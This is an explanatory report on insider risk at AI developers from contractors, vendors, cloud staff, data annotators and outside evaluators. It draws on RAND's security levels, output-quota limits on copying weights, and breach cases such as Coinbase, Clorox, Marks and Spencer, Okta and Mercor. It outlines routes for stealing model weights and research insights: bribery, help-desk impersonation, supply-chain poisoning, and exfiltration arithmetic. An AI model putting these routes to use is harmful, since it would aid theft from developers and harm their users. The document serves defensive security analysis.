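# Contractors, vendors, cloud staff and external testers as insider risk at AI developers

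## Who outside the payroll can reach an AI developer's sensitive assets?

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems or premises causes harm, whether on purpose, by carelessness, or because an attacker has taken over their access. At companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many people with this access are not employees. Other firms' staff write and rate training examples, run the cloud computers that train the models, replace failed parts in data centres, and build the models into partners' products. Outside evaluators test new models before release.

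The three forms of insider risk need different defences. A malicious insider intends harm or knowingly helps someone who does, often without knowing who that person really is. RAND, the American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a recruiter can lie about who is asking and why. For example, a spy might pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching a worker who finds the company too secretive. A careless insider leaks information without meaning to. RAND counts more than 20,000 US data breaches in public government records, and in over 11 percent of them the organisation accidentally disclosed the information itself. A compromised insider may have done nothing wrong, because an attacker is using that person's account.

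Attackers based in China breached the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, in this last way, using a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of background-check records. A supplier's worker can be an insider without being an employee because the worker's credentials can open the customer's systems. The difference is that the supplier, not the customer, usually hires, screens and disciplines that worker.

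### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief would also escape the developer's monitoring. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author adds that further training can remove any refusals the developer built in.

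*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes new architectures, better ways of cleaning data and tricks for making a finished model run faster, but not raw datasets or model weights.

Training data varies in sensitivity, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The instructions given to data annotators, who are paid to write, rate or label examples, are probably more sensitive than they look. They show what the developer wants its next model to be good at, and a detailed set can reveal part of a training method. The breach at Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI developers, made this a practical concern.

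People can also misuse an unreleased model without having its weights. Someone with a login can describe the model to a journalist or a competitor, or use it for something its developer would have blocked after launch. Unlike the loss of the other assets, the loss of user data (the conversations and files that customers submit) mainly hurts the customers.

Outsiders can tamper with assets as well as copy them. For example, an annotator who writes training examples can write bad ones. RAND lists data annotations among the things an attacker could tamper with, but it otherwise leaves sabotage aside, and its security levels concern theft.

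### Five groups and their access

The table below lists what each group can normally reach and how. "Could" marks access that the job doesn't require but the person's position allows unless a technical barrier prevents it. The rows on cloud administrators and hardware technicians follow attack routes that RAND describes. The rows on annotators and evaluators rely more on inference from their work, because RAND mentions annotators only briefly and discusses outside testers only as people who probe security. Individual contracts can give any group more or less access than the table shows.

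| Group | Weights | Algorithmic insights | Training data and instructions | Unreleased models | User data | Usual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data annotators | None | Read fragments, by inference from their tasks | Read and alter; copy by screenshot or photograph | Use through a rating tool | Read, if tasks include real conversations | A supplier's labelling platform |
| Cloud administrators | Could read, copy or alter | Could read or copy code and documents in the cloud | Could read, copy or alter | Could copy, with the weights | Could read or copy | Administrator rights over servers, storage and keys |
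| Hardware technicians | Could copy from unencrypted drives or through an implanted device | Could copy, where the machines hold code | Could copy from drives | Could copy, with the weights | Could copy from drives | Hands on servers, drives and cables |
| Partner engineers | Read or copy, if the partner runs its own copy; otherwise none | Read what the joint work requires | Usually only the partner's own data | Use; alter by further training where the deal allows | Read, for the partner's own customers | Shared code, hosted models, delivered weights |
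| Outside evaluators | Normally none | Read what the developer discloses for the test | Normally none | Use, often with reduced safeguards | Normally none | Test accounts and software keys; internal accounts for those working inside the developer |

Annotators and evaluators need sensitive material to do their jobs, so a developer can limit their access but not eliminate it. A cloud administrator has no reason to open a customer's files, so the risk depends on whether anything stronger than a rule prevents it. Access varies most among partner engineers. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection, and in one of them the developer has handed the weights to a separate organisation that runs the model on its own machines.

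RAND recommends that developers that want protection against insiders hire an elite outside team to test their security, and give it the system's design, its code and a set of employee credentials. The team could easily have wider access than most of the staff.

### RAND's security levels

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as bugging a room), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

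RAND's catalogue has no separate category for insiders. It lists deliberate betrayal under human intelligence, honest mistakes under various technical categories, and "vendors with access to information" under supply chain attacks. A contractor who takes a bribe therefore fits two categories. This overlap does no harm in a catalogue, but if a company makes its procurement team responsible for suppliers and its personnel team responsible for insiders, neither may be watching the contractor.

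RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Some measures that bear on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | People get only the access their work needs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | The security team reviews new vendors; data centres log visitors |
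| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money and far more access | No third-party service has access to the weights; suppliers who could reach sensitive material match the developer's security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | No one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval |
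| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Supervision of everyone with physical access; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources |

RAND's security levels first account for insiders at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that meets SL2 has therefore shown very little about what a contractor with a valid login could do.

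Even at SL3, RAND's screening recommendations don't clearly cover non-employees. RAND asks for background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. It asks that suppliers' security be "commensurate" with the developer's, but doesn't say who should screen the suppliers' individual workers. A company policy that copied this wording could fail to cover contractors at all.

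RAND allows SL3 weights to sit on dedicated machines in a cloud provider's data centre, so the ban on third-party access presumably applies to services that work with the weights, not to the company that houses them. If so, RAND assumes at SL3 that the host's staff can be kept out. It suspects that standard cloud service cannot meet the stricter isolation it asks for at SL4.

### Cutting the number of people with access

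Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, said in the August 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. The numbers may have changed since. Nevo uses a short calculation to argue for giving fewer people access. If a company gives *n* people full access, and each independently has a probability *p* of never leaking, then the chance of at least one leak is 1 − *pⁿ*. With 50 people and a 98 percent chance that each never leaks, the chance of at least one leak is about 64 percent.

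The 98 percent figure is only an illustration, but the formula shows that a larger group requires more trust in each member. With 20 people the chance of a leak falls to 33 percent, and with 100 it rises to 87 percent. To hold it to 5 percent with 50 people, a company would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of each one. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could name 50 employees who met even the 98 percent standard, and it seems harder still to name 50 people hired by another firm who do. The formula also assumes that each person's risk is independent, but one resentful team or one compromised supplier could raise the risk for many people together.

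RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, no more than 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 to make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

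Developers can avoid that dispute by limiting what access allows. A person can query a model all day through a narrow interface without being able to copy the model itself. RAND suggests, as one option, a quota of one gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. At that rate, one person would take about 83 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, and 50 people working together would take 20 months. Models also tend to work reasonably well when compressed to a quarter of their usual size, which would cut the group's time to five months. RAND therefore advises setting limits with a wide margin.

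### Why insights are harder to guard

All of this depends on weights being very large files that a developer can keep in a few places. Algorithmic insights, by contrast, are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who note that some of the most valuable are also the most compact. A limit on output would not stop a few lines of pseudocode from leaking. The idea behind the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

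Their report draws on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. It keeps most of the earlier attack vectors and lists 44 in total, six of them specific to insights. Two of the new ones are shoulder surfing and elicitation, where someone draws information out of a researcher through friendly conversation. In 2016 experiments at 46 companies, hired testers read sensitive information off screens and desks in 91 percent of attempts. The experts rated human intelligence gathering as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

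More outsiders can reach insights than weights. The report's list of relevant vendors includes cloud providers that hold research code, the makers of collaboration tools such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, security products that can read the codebase, and contractors and consultants with access to technical systems. A developer that counted only the people with access to weights would miss many of these companies, because they never handle a weight file.

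The report recommends compartmentalisation, which means splitting up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second of the report's five levels, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, the fourth separates the compartments cryptographically, and the fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. These restrictions hinder research considerably, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that the strict measures were both effective and burdensome, but disagreed over whether any particular insight justified them.

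A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers. It may be worth more than the weights to a rival that has these, because it also improves every later model. The report cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

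### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked permanently, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

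In the Mistral case, according to the company's chief executive, an "overenthusiastic employee" of a client anonymously posted a model known as Miqu on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The chief executive responded by joking that the poster might consider giving credit. Whether this was theft depends on the definition, since the client had the weights legitimately and nobody broke in. It is a clear enough case of insider risk, because someone outside the payroll had authorised access and published the model. But Mistral had been passing the model to clients fairly freely, so the case is weaker evidence about developers that guard their weights closely.

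The December 2025 finding is now a year old, and there is too little evidence since then to say with confidence that it still holds. The accusations that drew official attention in 2026 concern distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of using it to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because the resulting model can substitute for the original, but the copier never obtains the original weights and needs no insider.

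An absence of publicly reported incidents would also be weaker evidence of security than it seems. RAND notes that most sophisticated intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

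## How have outsourced staff and vendors caused breaches at technology companies?

AI developers have disclosed few insider incidents, so most of the evidence on how outside workers' access leads to harm comes from other companies. Some of the best-documented recent cases involve outsourced customer-support agents and IT help desks. Two of the victims, the bleach maker Clorox and the British retailer Marks and Spencer, aren't technology companies, but the contractors that ran their help desks are.

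### Support agents who took bribes

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, used support agents outside the United States whose tools showed customers' names, addresses, account data and images of government identity documents. *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (Claims Journal, 2025) reported that criminals offered some of these agents cash to copy the records. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. Coinbase disclosed the theft on 15 May 2025.

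Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the bribery affected tens of thousands of Coinbase customers and linked it to TaskUs, a company that supplies outsourced support staff. Coinbase's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission refers only to "multiple contractors or employees" in support roles abroad, without specifying how many worked for a supplier.

According to Coinbase's filing, as reported by CyberInsider, security tools had already flagged the unauthorised access, and the company had dismissed the workers and strengthened its fraud detection, but by then the data had been taken. Executives learned of the larger theft on 11 May, when the attackers emailed to demand $20 million for their silence. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. Security Boulevard's *Coinbase Says Breach May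 Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty* (2025) gives the company's cost estimate as $180 million to $400 million, covering repairs and repayments to customers.

There may also have been signs outside the company. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, quotes an independent investigator who warned in February 2025 that Coinbase users were losing tens of millions of dollars a month to scams. Scammers have other ways of finding victims, so the warning doesn't prove that they were already using the stolen records.

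White also cites reports that the agents earned less than $5,000 a year. At $5,000 a year, bribing ten agents with ten years' pay each would cost $500,000, or 2.5 percent of the ransom demand. Better pay would raise the price of a bribe, but probably not by enough to deter someone who expects to make millions. Limiting how many records one agent can open seems more promising, because an attacker would get fewer records from each bribe.

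### Help desks that let attackers in

A help-desk worker without access to anything valuable can still give an outsider access to it, because the job includes resetting passwords and second login factors, such as a code from a phone. A caller who gets both reset can reach whatever the real account holder can.

In a suit filed in California on 22 July 2025, Clorox alleges that it lost control of its network in 2023 after an attacker phoned its service desk, posed as an employee and received credentials. Cognizant, an IT services company, had run the desk since 2013. Clorox required the desk to verify callers through an internal system called MyID and to notify the relevant people after any credential reset, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords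 Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial call transcripts from the complaint, in which agents reset passwords without even asking for an employee number or a manager's name. In one, the agent offers to "provide the password to you" after the caller complains of not having one.

Clorox puts its losses at $380 million and accuses Cognizant of breach of contract, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably. In a longer statement published by Cyber Daily, it blamed Clorox's "inept internal cyber security system". Clorox chose the transcript extracts, and they remain allegations. The two positions are partly compatible, because an agent could have ignored the identity check and Clorox could still be at fault if one reset password gave access to too much of its network.

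The attackers who entered Marks and Spencer (M&S) in April 2025 seem to have prepared more carefully. The chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that they posed as a particular person, had that person's details, and "didn't just rock up" and ask for a new password (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Part of the entry involved a third party. The attackers got in on 17 April. M&S noticed them late in the afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and first heard from them directly about a week after the break-in.

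M&S shut down many of its systems to contain the attack. It went 46 days without online sales, according to Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026). The attackers also stole data. The company estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance payments. Norman said a mixture of old and new systems had made the network hard to divide into compartments, so an intruder could move around more easily.

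He also said that 50,000 people worked on those systems, including contractors and possibly outsourced staff in India, and that an attacker needed to fool only one of them. The formula Nevo applied to leaks of model weights also applies here. If each of the 50,000 had a one in 100,000 chance of falling for an impersonator, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 39 percent.

The supplier's part in the attack is still disputed. Press reports linked the attack to Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Indian company that ran the M&S service desk. SC Media's *Third-party breach reportedly facilitated M&S hack* cites a Reuters source's claim that the attackers used M&S logins belonging to at least two TCS employees. Beyond The Vote's *Letter to Tata Consultancy Services relating to cyber attacks* (2025) records that in September 2025 the chair of the parliamentary committee wrote to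 TCS about a BBC report that the ransom email had apparently come from a TCS employee's account. A TCS board member had earlier told shareholders that none of the company's "systems or users were compromised", according to Kalkine.

These versions of events may conflict less than they seem to. If the attackers used accounts that M&S had issued to TCS staff, the traces would be in M&S's systems, and TCS could search its own network and find nothing. That would fit TCS's denial about its systems, but it fits the denial about its users less well. It is unclear whether the attackers tricked a help-desk agent, as Clorox alleges happened in its own case, or logged in with details they had already stolen.

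M&S appointed a new service-desk provider that summer. It told reporters that the tender had begun in January, before the attack, and teiss notes that M&S kept TCS for other work, so the switch is weak evidence that M&S blamed TCS. During the recovery, M&S at first stopped all remote work on its systems and made everyone working on the recovery come into a protected data centre. Norman acknowledged that this was slower than using outsourced staff around the world.

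### Support firms that attackers took over

Okta sells login systems to other companies, so an intruder in its support tools might reach many businesses at once. Sitel, a customer-service company, supplied contract workers for Okta's support organisation (Okta, 2022). On 20 January 2022, Okta's security team received an alert that someone had tried to add a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The attempt failed, and Okta reset the account and notified Sitel, which hired a forensic firm (Okta, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise*, 2022).

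The public learned of the breach only in March, when the extortion group Lapsus$ posted screenshots of Okta's internal systems, according to The Hacker News (2022). Okta then said that the intrusion might have affected as many as 366 customers. It did not yet know what the intruder had done, so it had to count every customer whose account any Sitel support engineer had opened during the five days in question. The final investigation found that the attackers had controlled one engineer's workstation for 25 minutes and had reached two customers' accounts.

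Okta ended its relationship with Sitel. It also took over managing the devices that other firms' staff use to reach its support tools, according to Tech Newsday's *Okta now manages devices of third parties accessing its customer support tools* (2022). The second change probably matters more, because the attackers got in through a computer Okta didn't control, and a new supplier would have brought its own computers.

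On 3 October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach involving its support supplier, the Dutch company 5CA. The two companies disagree about where the breach happened. Discord later said the attackers may have obtained photographs of government identity documents from about 70,000 users. 5CA had been using the photographs to check users' ages. The attackers claimed to have more than two million photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

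Discord called the incident a breach of 5CA, not of Discord. Cyber Daily's *Third party named by Discord over ID breach* (2025) reports that 5CA denied anyone had hacked its systems and gave "human error" as the likely cause. Human error could mean anything from a reused password to an agent deceived by a caller, and each would need a different remedy.

The loss would have been smaller if fewer photographs had been stored. By February 2026, Discord was facing criticism again, this time over the identity-checking company Persona. According to Fortune (2026), Discord said that its test with Persona had involved only a small number of users and that their information could be stored for up to seven days before deletion. A supplier's worker can still steal data under such a limit, but there is less to take on any one day.

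### What the third-party statistics count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that third parties were involved in 48 percent of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in the reporting year from November 2024 to October 2025. The US telecoms company collects breach records each year from police forces, insurers, investigators and other contributors. It counts an incident as a breach only if it confirms that data reached someone unauthorised.

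The table covers the three editions that use the third-party measure. It also shows the share of breaches in Privilege Misuse, the category where Verizon puts malicious insiders.

| Edition | Confirmed breaches | Third party involved | Privilege Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 10,000 | 15% | 8% |
| 2025 | More than 12,000 | 30% | 7% |
| 2026 | More than 22,000 | 48% | 3% |

The 48 percent covers far more than breaches caused by suppliers' workers. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) introduced the measure, using the "broadest possible interpretation" of a third party, and put the previous year's figure at 9 percent. The measure includes breaches in which attackers enter through a business partner, as in the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning company. It includes thefts from a company that stores the victim's data,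 and malicious code hidden in a supplier's software updates. Verizon also counts attacks on flaws in software that the victim bought, a choice it called controversial.

Software flaws drove the 2024 figure. Dark Reading's *Supply Chain Breaches Up 68% Year Over Year, According to DBIR* attributed the numbers as much to how breaches were counted as to attacks. The 2025 figure also included software flaws, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

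Flaws in suppliers' products could account for much of the 2026 figure too. Verizon analysed how attackers got in for roughly 20,000 breaches, and in 31 percent of them, or about 6,200, the attackers exploited a flaw. Third parties were involved in about 10,600 breaches overall. If every exploited flaw was in a supplier's product, flaws would account for nearly 60 percent of those breaches. The true share is probably lower, since some of the flaws must have been in software that the victims wrote themselves.

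Many of the remaining cases involve no misbehaving worker either. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) describes one of Verizon's examples, in which attackers stole the digital tokens that connected a sales application, Salesloft Drift, to its customers' accounts on another company's platform. They used the tokens to copy customer data directly, without having to bribe or call a support agent.

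The Privilege Misuse category fits the question better, but its roughly 660 breaches in the 2026 data include those caused by companies' own employees. It would also leave out a help-desk agent who believed a false caller, or an engineer whose workstation an attacker controlled, because neither meant any harm. Verizon's classification doesn't treat a partner as the culprit when attackers only pass through it. The number of breaches that begin with an outside worker's access, whether through malice, carelessness or a stolen account, must lie between the two figures, which are too far apart to support an estimate.

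The third-party share also varies by industry, from 32 percent in healthcare to 68 percent in retail. Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules and sample sizes affect these comparisons.

TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* quotes the report's conclusion that many third-party incidents result from weak authentication or from accounts with more rights than they need. Only 23 percent of the third-party organisations Verizon examined had fully fixed missing or badly configured second login factors on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. A company that gives suppliers access can at least require a second factor on the accounts it issues to them.

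### How far the cases carry over to AI developers

Support agents can access large numbers of customer records because their work requires it. An AI developer's support staff could presumably see account details too, and perhaps conversations that users complain about. The Coinbase and Discord cases are therefore fairly direct evidence about the risk to user data, but much weaker evidence about the risk to model weights, which support agents have no reason to access.

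Data annotators may be the people at AI developers whose working conditions most resemble those of Coinbase's support agents. Many also work for an outside supplier and through its platform, but they may see an unreleased model or the instructions for training one. An attacker could bribe an annotator for this material, as attackers bribed support agents for customer records.

The help-desk cases apply more readily to AI developers, because the attackers were after accounts and any large company has to reset passwords. If an outsourced desk can reset both the password and the second factor of an AI researcher, a caller who deceives the desk gets the researcher's access. A developer could close this route by having its own security staff handle resets for the most sensitive accounts, though a researcher who loses a phone would wait longer to regain access.

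The technical limits around the asset determine what the caller could then take. The attackers were inside M&S's systems for two days before anyone noticed. On an unrestricted one-gigabit connection, an attacker could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. Under RAND's suggested monthly quota, they could copy almost nothing in two days. Algorithmic insights are far more compact, and even the 25 minutes that Okta's intruders had would be enough to read a design document.

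A theft from an AI developer would also cause a different kind of loss. Coinbase can repay customers and M&S can reopen its website, but a developer can't take back weights that someone else has copied. A cost of $400 million or £300 million is therefore a poor guide to what such a theft would cost.

Most of the attackers in this record wanted money. In Verizon's 2026 data, 84 percent of breaches in the information industry, which includes software companies, had a financial motive and 16 percent involved espionage. Criminals who want a ransom eventually have to contact the victim, while a spy prefers to stay hidden. If criminals could bribe support agents and deceive help desk staff, a state intelligence service, with more patience and money, could surely do the same. The cases don't show how often states try.

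These cases rarely involved sabotage either. The workers at Coinbase copied data but did not damage its systems, unlike the dismissed contractor staff who deleted US government databases. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the risk that an outsider tampers with training data.

The known cases are also skewed towards incidents that were hard to keep quiet. Coinbase had to inform investors, Discord had to account for users' identity documents, and M&S had to close its online shop. Okta's breach became public because the attackers posted screenshots. If someone copied a training method and left, nothing similar would make the theft public. Some breaches at suppliers to AI companies, including Mixpanel and Fireworks AI, have become public, but breaches tend to come to light more reliably when they involve customers' data than when they involve a research idea.

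Reporting rules can considerably change the share of recorded breaches attributed to insiders. In Verizon's 2024 report, that share rose from 20 to 35 percent, partly because new contributors supplied cases that the law required organisations to disclose. Almost three-quarters of those insider breaches were simple mistakes. Verizon said the increase supported its suspicion that mistakes are more common than press coverage suggests. If AI developers had to report every leak of research material, their figures might shift in a similar way, and careless contractors might turn out to be a bigger problem than corrupt ones.

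None of these sources shows how likely an outside worker is to misuse access. Verizon's percentages are shares of breaches, so calculating the risk per worker would also require knowing how many people had the same access and did not misuse it, including those who turned down a bribe.

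## What have data annotators and their employers leaked?

Data annotators are probably the largest group of outsiders who handle AI developers' confidential material. Mercor, one of the bigger suppliers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to a Chinese-language feature, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026). Most of the known leaks came from the suppliers rather than the annotators, and few involved a worker who meant harm.

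### From the developer's brief to the worker's screen

A developer usually gives annotation work to a data vendor, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. The vendor turns the developer's request into instructions, recruits people to follow them and checks the results. The work takes place on a labelling platform, which the developer or the vendor may run. Separate recruiting firms can also be involved. One writer, called Katya in the feature, first came across Mercor through a LinkedIn advertisement from one such firm, Crossing Hurdles.

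Katya signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for.

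The lists of criteria, often called rubrics, are more sensitive than ordinary paperwork. A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Developers therefore pay experts to write down what good work looks like, and train their models against those criteria. A rival with all the rubrics for a skill would have much of what it needed to train its own model the same way.

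Mercor cancelled that project within days and offered Katya another, rating a chatbot's conversations with real users. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English from Malaysia and Vietnam. In a short time, Katya had seen both what a developer wanted its model to learn and what members of the public had typed to a chatbot.

The table generalises from cases like this one, and individual projects will differ.

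| Step | What it usually exposes |
|---|---|
| Developer's brief | Priorities for the next model and the weaknesses it should fix |
| Data vendor | Instructions and finished data for whole projects, often for several rival developers; workers' identity and pay records |
| Labelling platform | Prompts, outputs from unreleased models, ratings, and user conversations if tasks include them |
| Individual worker | Instructions and examples for one part of a project, and whatever colleagues discuss in its chat channel |

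### Documents that anyone could open

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters found at least 85 of these documents, totaling thousands of pages, some labeled "confidential". They included Google's instructions for fixing weaknesses in its chatbot, then called Bard, and hundreds of conversation prompts for an xAI project. Other files listed the private email addresses of thousands of workers, and outsiders could edit some of the files. Scale said it had disabled public sharing from its systems and would investigate.

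Anyone with the link could read these files without bribing or deceiving a worker. Open links are convenient for a company that has to send the same instructions to thousands of people on short contracts, many of whom have no company account. Cancelling a worker's account would have achieved little, because the link would still have worked.

Two similar leaks at Surge AI followed in July 2025. The magazine *Inc.* obtained a safety guide that told workers how chatbots should handle subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Business Insider found an open spreadsheet listing more than 120 websites that workers could use when improving Anthropic's models and more than 50 that they couldn't. Anthropic said it had not known the list existed, which is plausible, because vendors write their own working documents. A developer therefore can't protect its plans just by tracking the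 files it has sent out.

These leaks seem less serious than the loss of a new training method. A list of approved websites probably wouldn't help a competitor much, and instructions for improving Bard lost most of their value once Google replaced it. But the same open links could have exposed something more valuable.

### Private images and conversations

The best-documented case of workers sharing users' or testers' private material involves images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that workers in Venezuela, who were labelling the images for Scale AI, had posted some of them in closed social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot said that the people in the homes had agreed to the recording and that it would end its relationship with the supplier responsible.

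The workers had posted the images in groups where annotators discussed their work. This looks more like carelessness than malice, and a supervised place to ask questions about difficult images might have prevented it. A rule against sharing would probably have been less effective, since the images were already confidential.

In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbot had seen users' names, phone numbers and photographs. In early 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that annotators in Nairobi, working for a supplier called Sama, had seen intimate footage recorded by Meta's smart glasses. In both cases the workers told journalists what they had seen, and there is no sign that they published the material. Meta could have reduced the risk by removing names and faces before the material left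 its systems, although automatic filters miss some of them.

### The Mercor breach

The theft from Mercor in March 2026 began with an attack on a supplier of one of its suppliers. A criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing new releases. LiteLLM is a free tool that connects applications to AI models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the group used the Trivy attack to get a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

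LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. The malicious code searched any computer that installed them for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Companies whose systems automatically installed the newest version were exposed, unless they had set those systems to use a specific older one. LiteLLM had obtained security certifications through the compliance firm Delve.

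Removing the poisoned versions didn't cancel the stolen credentials. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data. It also says that Mercor "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but six days was long enough to copy four terabytes at an average of about 60 megabits per second, which an ordinary office connection can manage.

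Lapsus$, the group that had posted Okta's screenshots, said it had Mercor's data and put it up for auction. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that the group claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while later reports put the attackers' figure at four terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' own claims, listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. If that is right, records from recruiting and checking workers made up over 70 percent of the stolen data.

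Mercor confirmed in early April that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, but did not answer questions about Lapsus$'s claims (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*). By then, Lapsus$ had posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation and that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information. Lawsuits put the number at more than 40,000, which is compatible with Mercor's description because 40,000 is less than 1 percent of five million. Mercor also said it had found no fraudulent use of the data, and offered those affected two years of credit monitoring.

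The effect on developers is harder to establish. Mercor called it "very limited" because many customers keep the work on their own platforms. The attackers therefore probably missed much of the finished training data. But Katya's project was coordinated in Slack, and the attackers seem to have obtained Slack messages. Even a developer that hosts every task itself can lose the instructions if the vendor's managers discuss them elsewhere. People who used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 reportedly drew on details from the Mercor breach, which suggests some of the stolen information was useful.

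Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects during its investigation. OpenAI said that the breach did not affect its users' data, but it was still checking its proprietary datasets, according to Benzinga. Anthropic declined to comment to the *Wall Street Journal* (Bindley, 2026). No developer seems to have publicly confirmed losing a training method.

Meta later said it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor was not counting Meta as one of them.

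The first five class actions reached federal courts in California and Texas between 1 and 7 April, by ComplianceHub.Wiki's count. By 22 April there were at least seven. Mercor disputes the claims, calling them "speculative", and there seems to be no ruling on the merits yet. Its agreement with workers requires arbitration, according to the law firm ClaimsHero, so Mercor may try to move the claims out of court.

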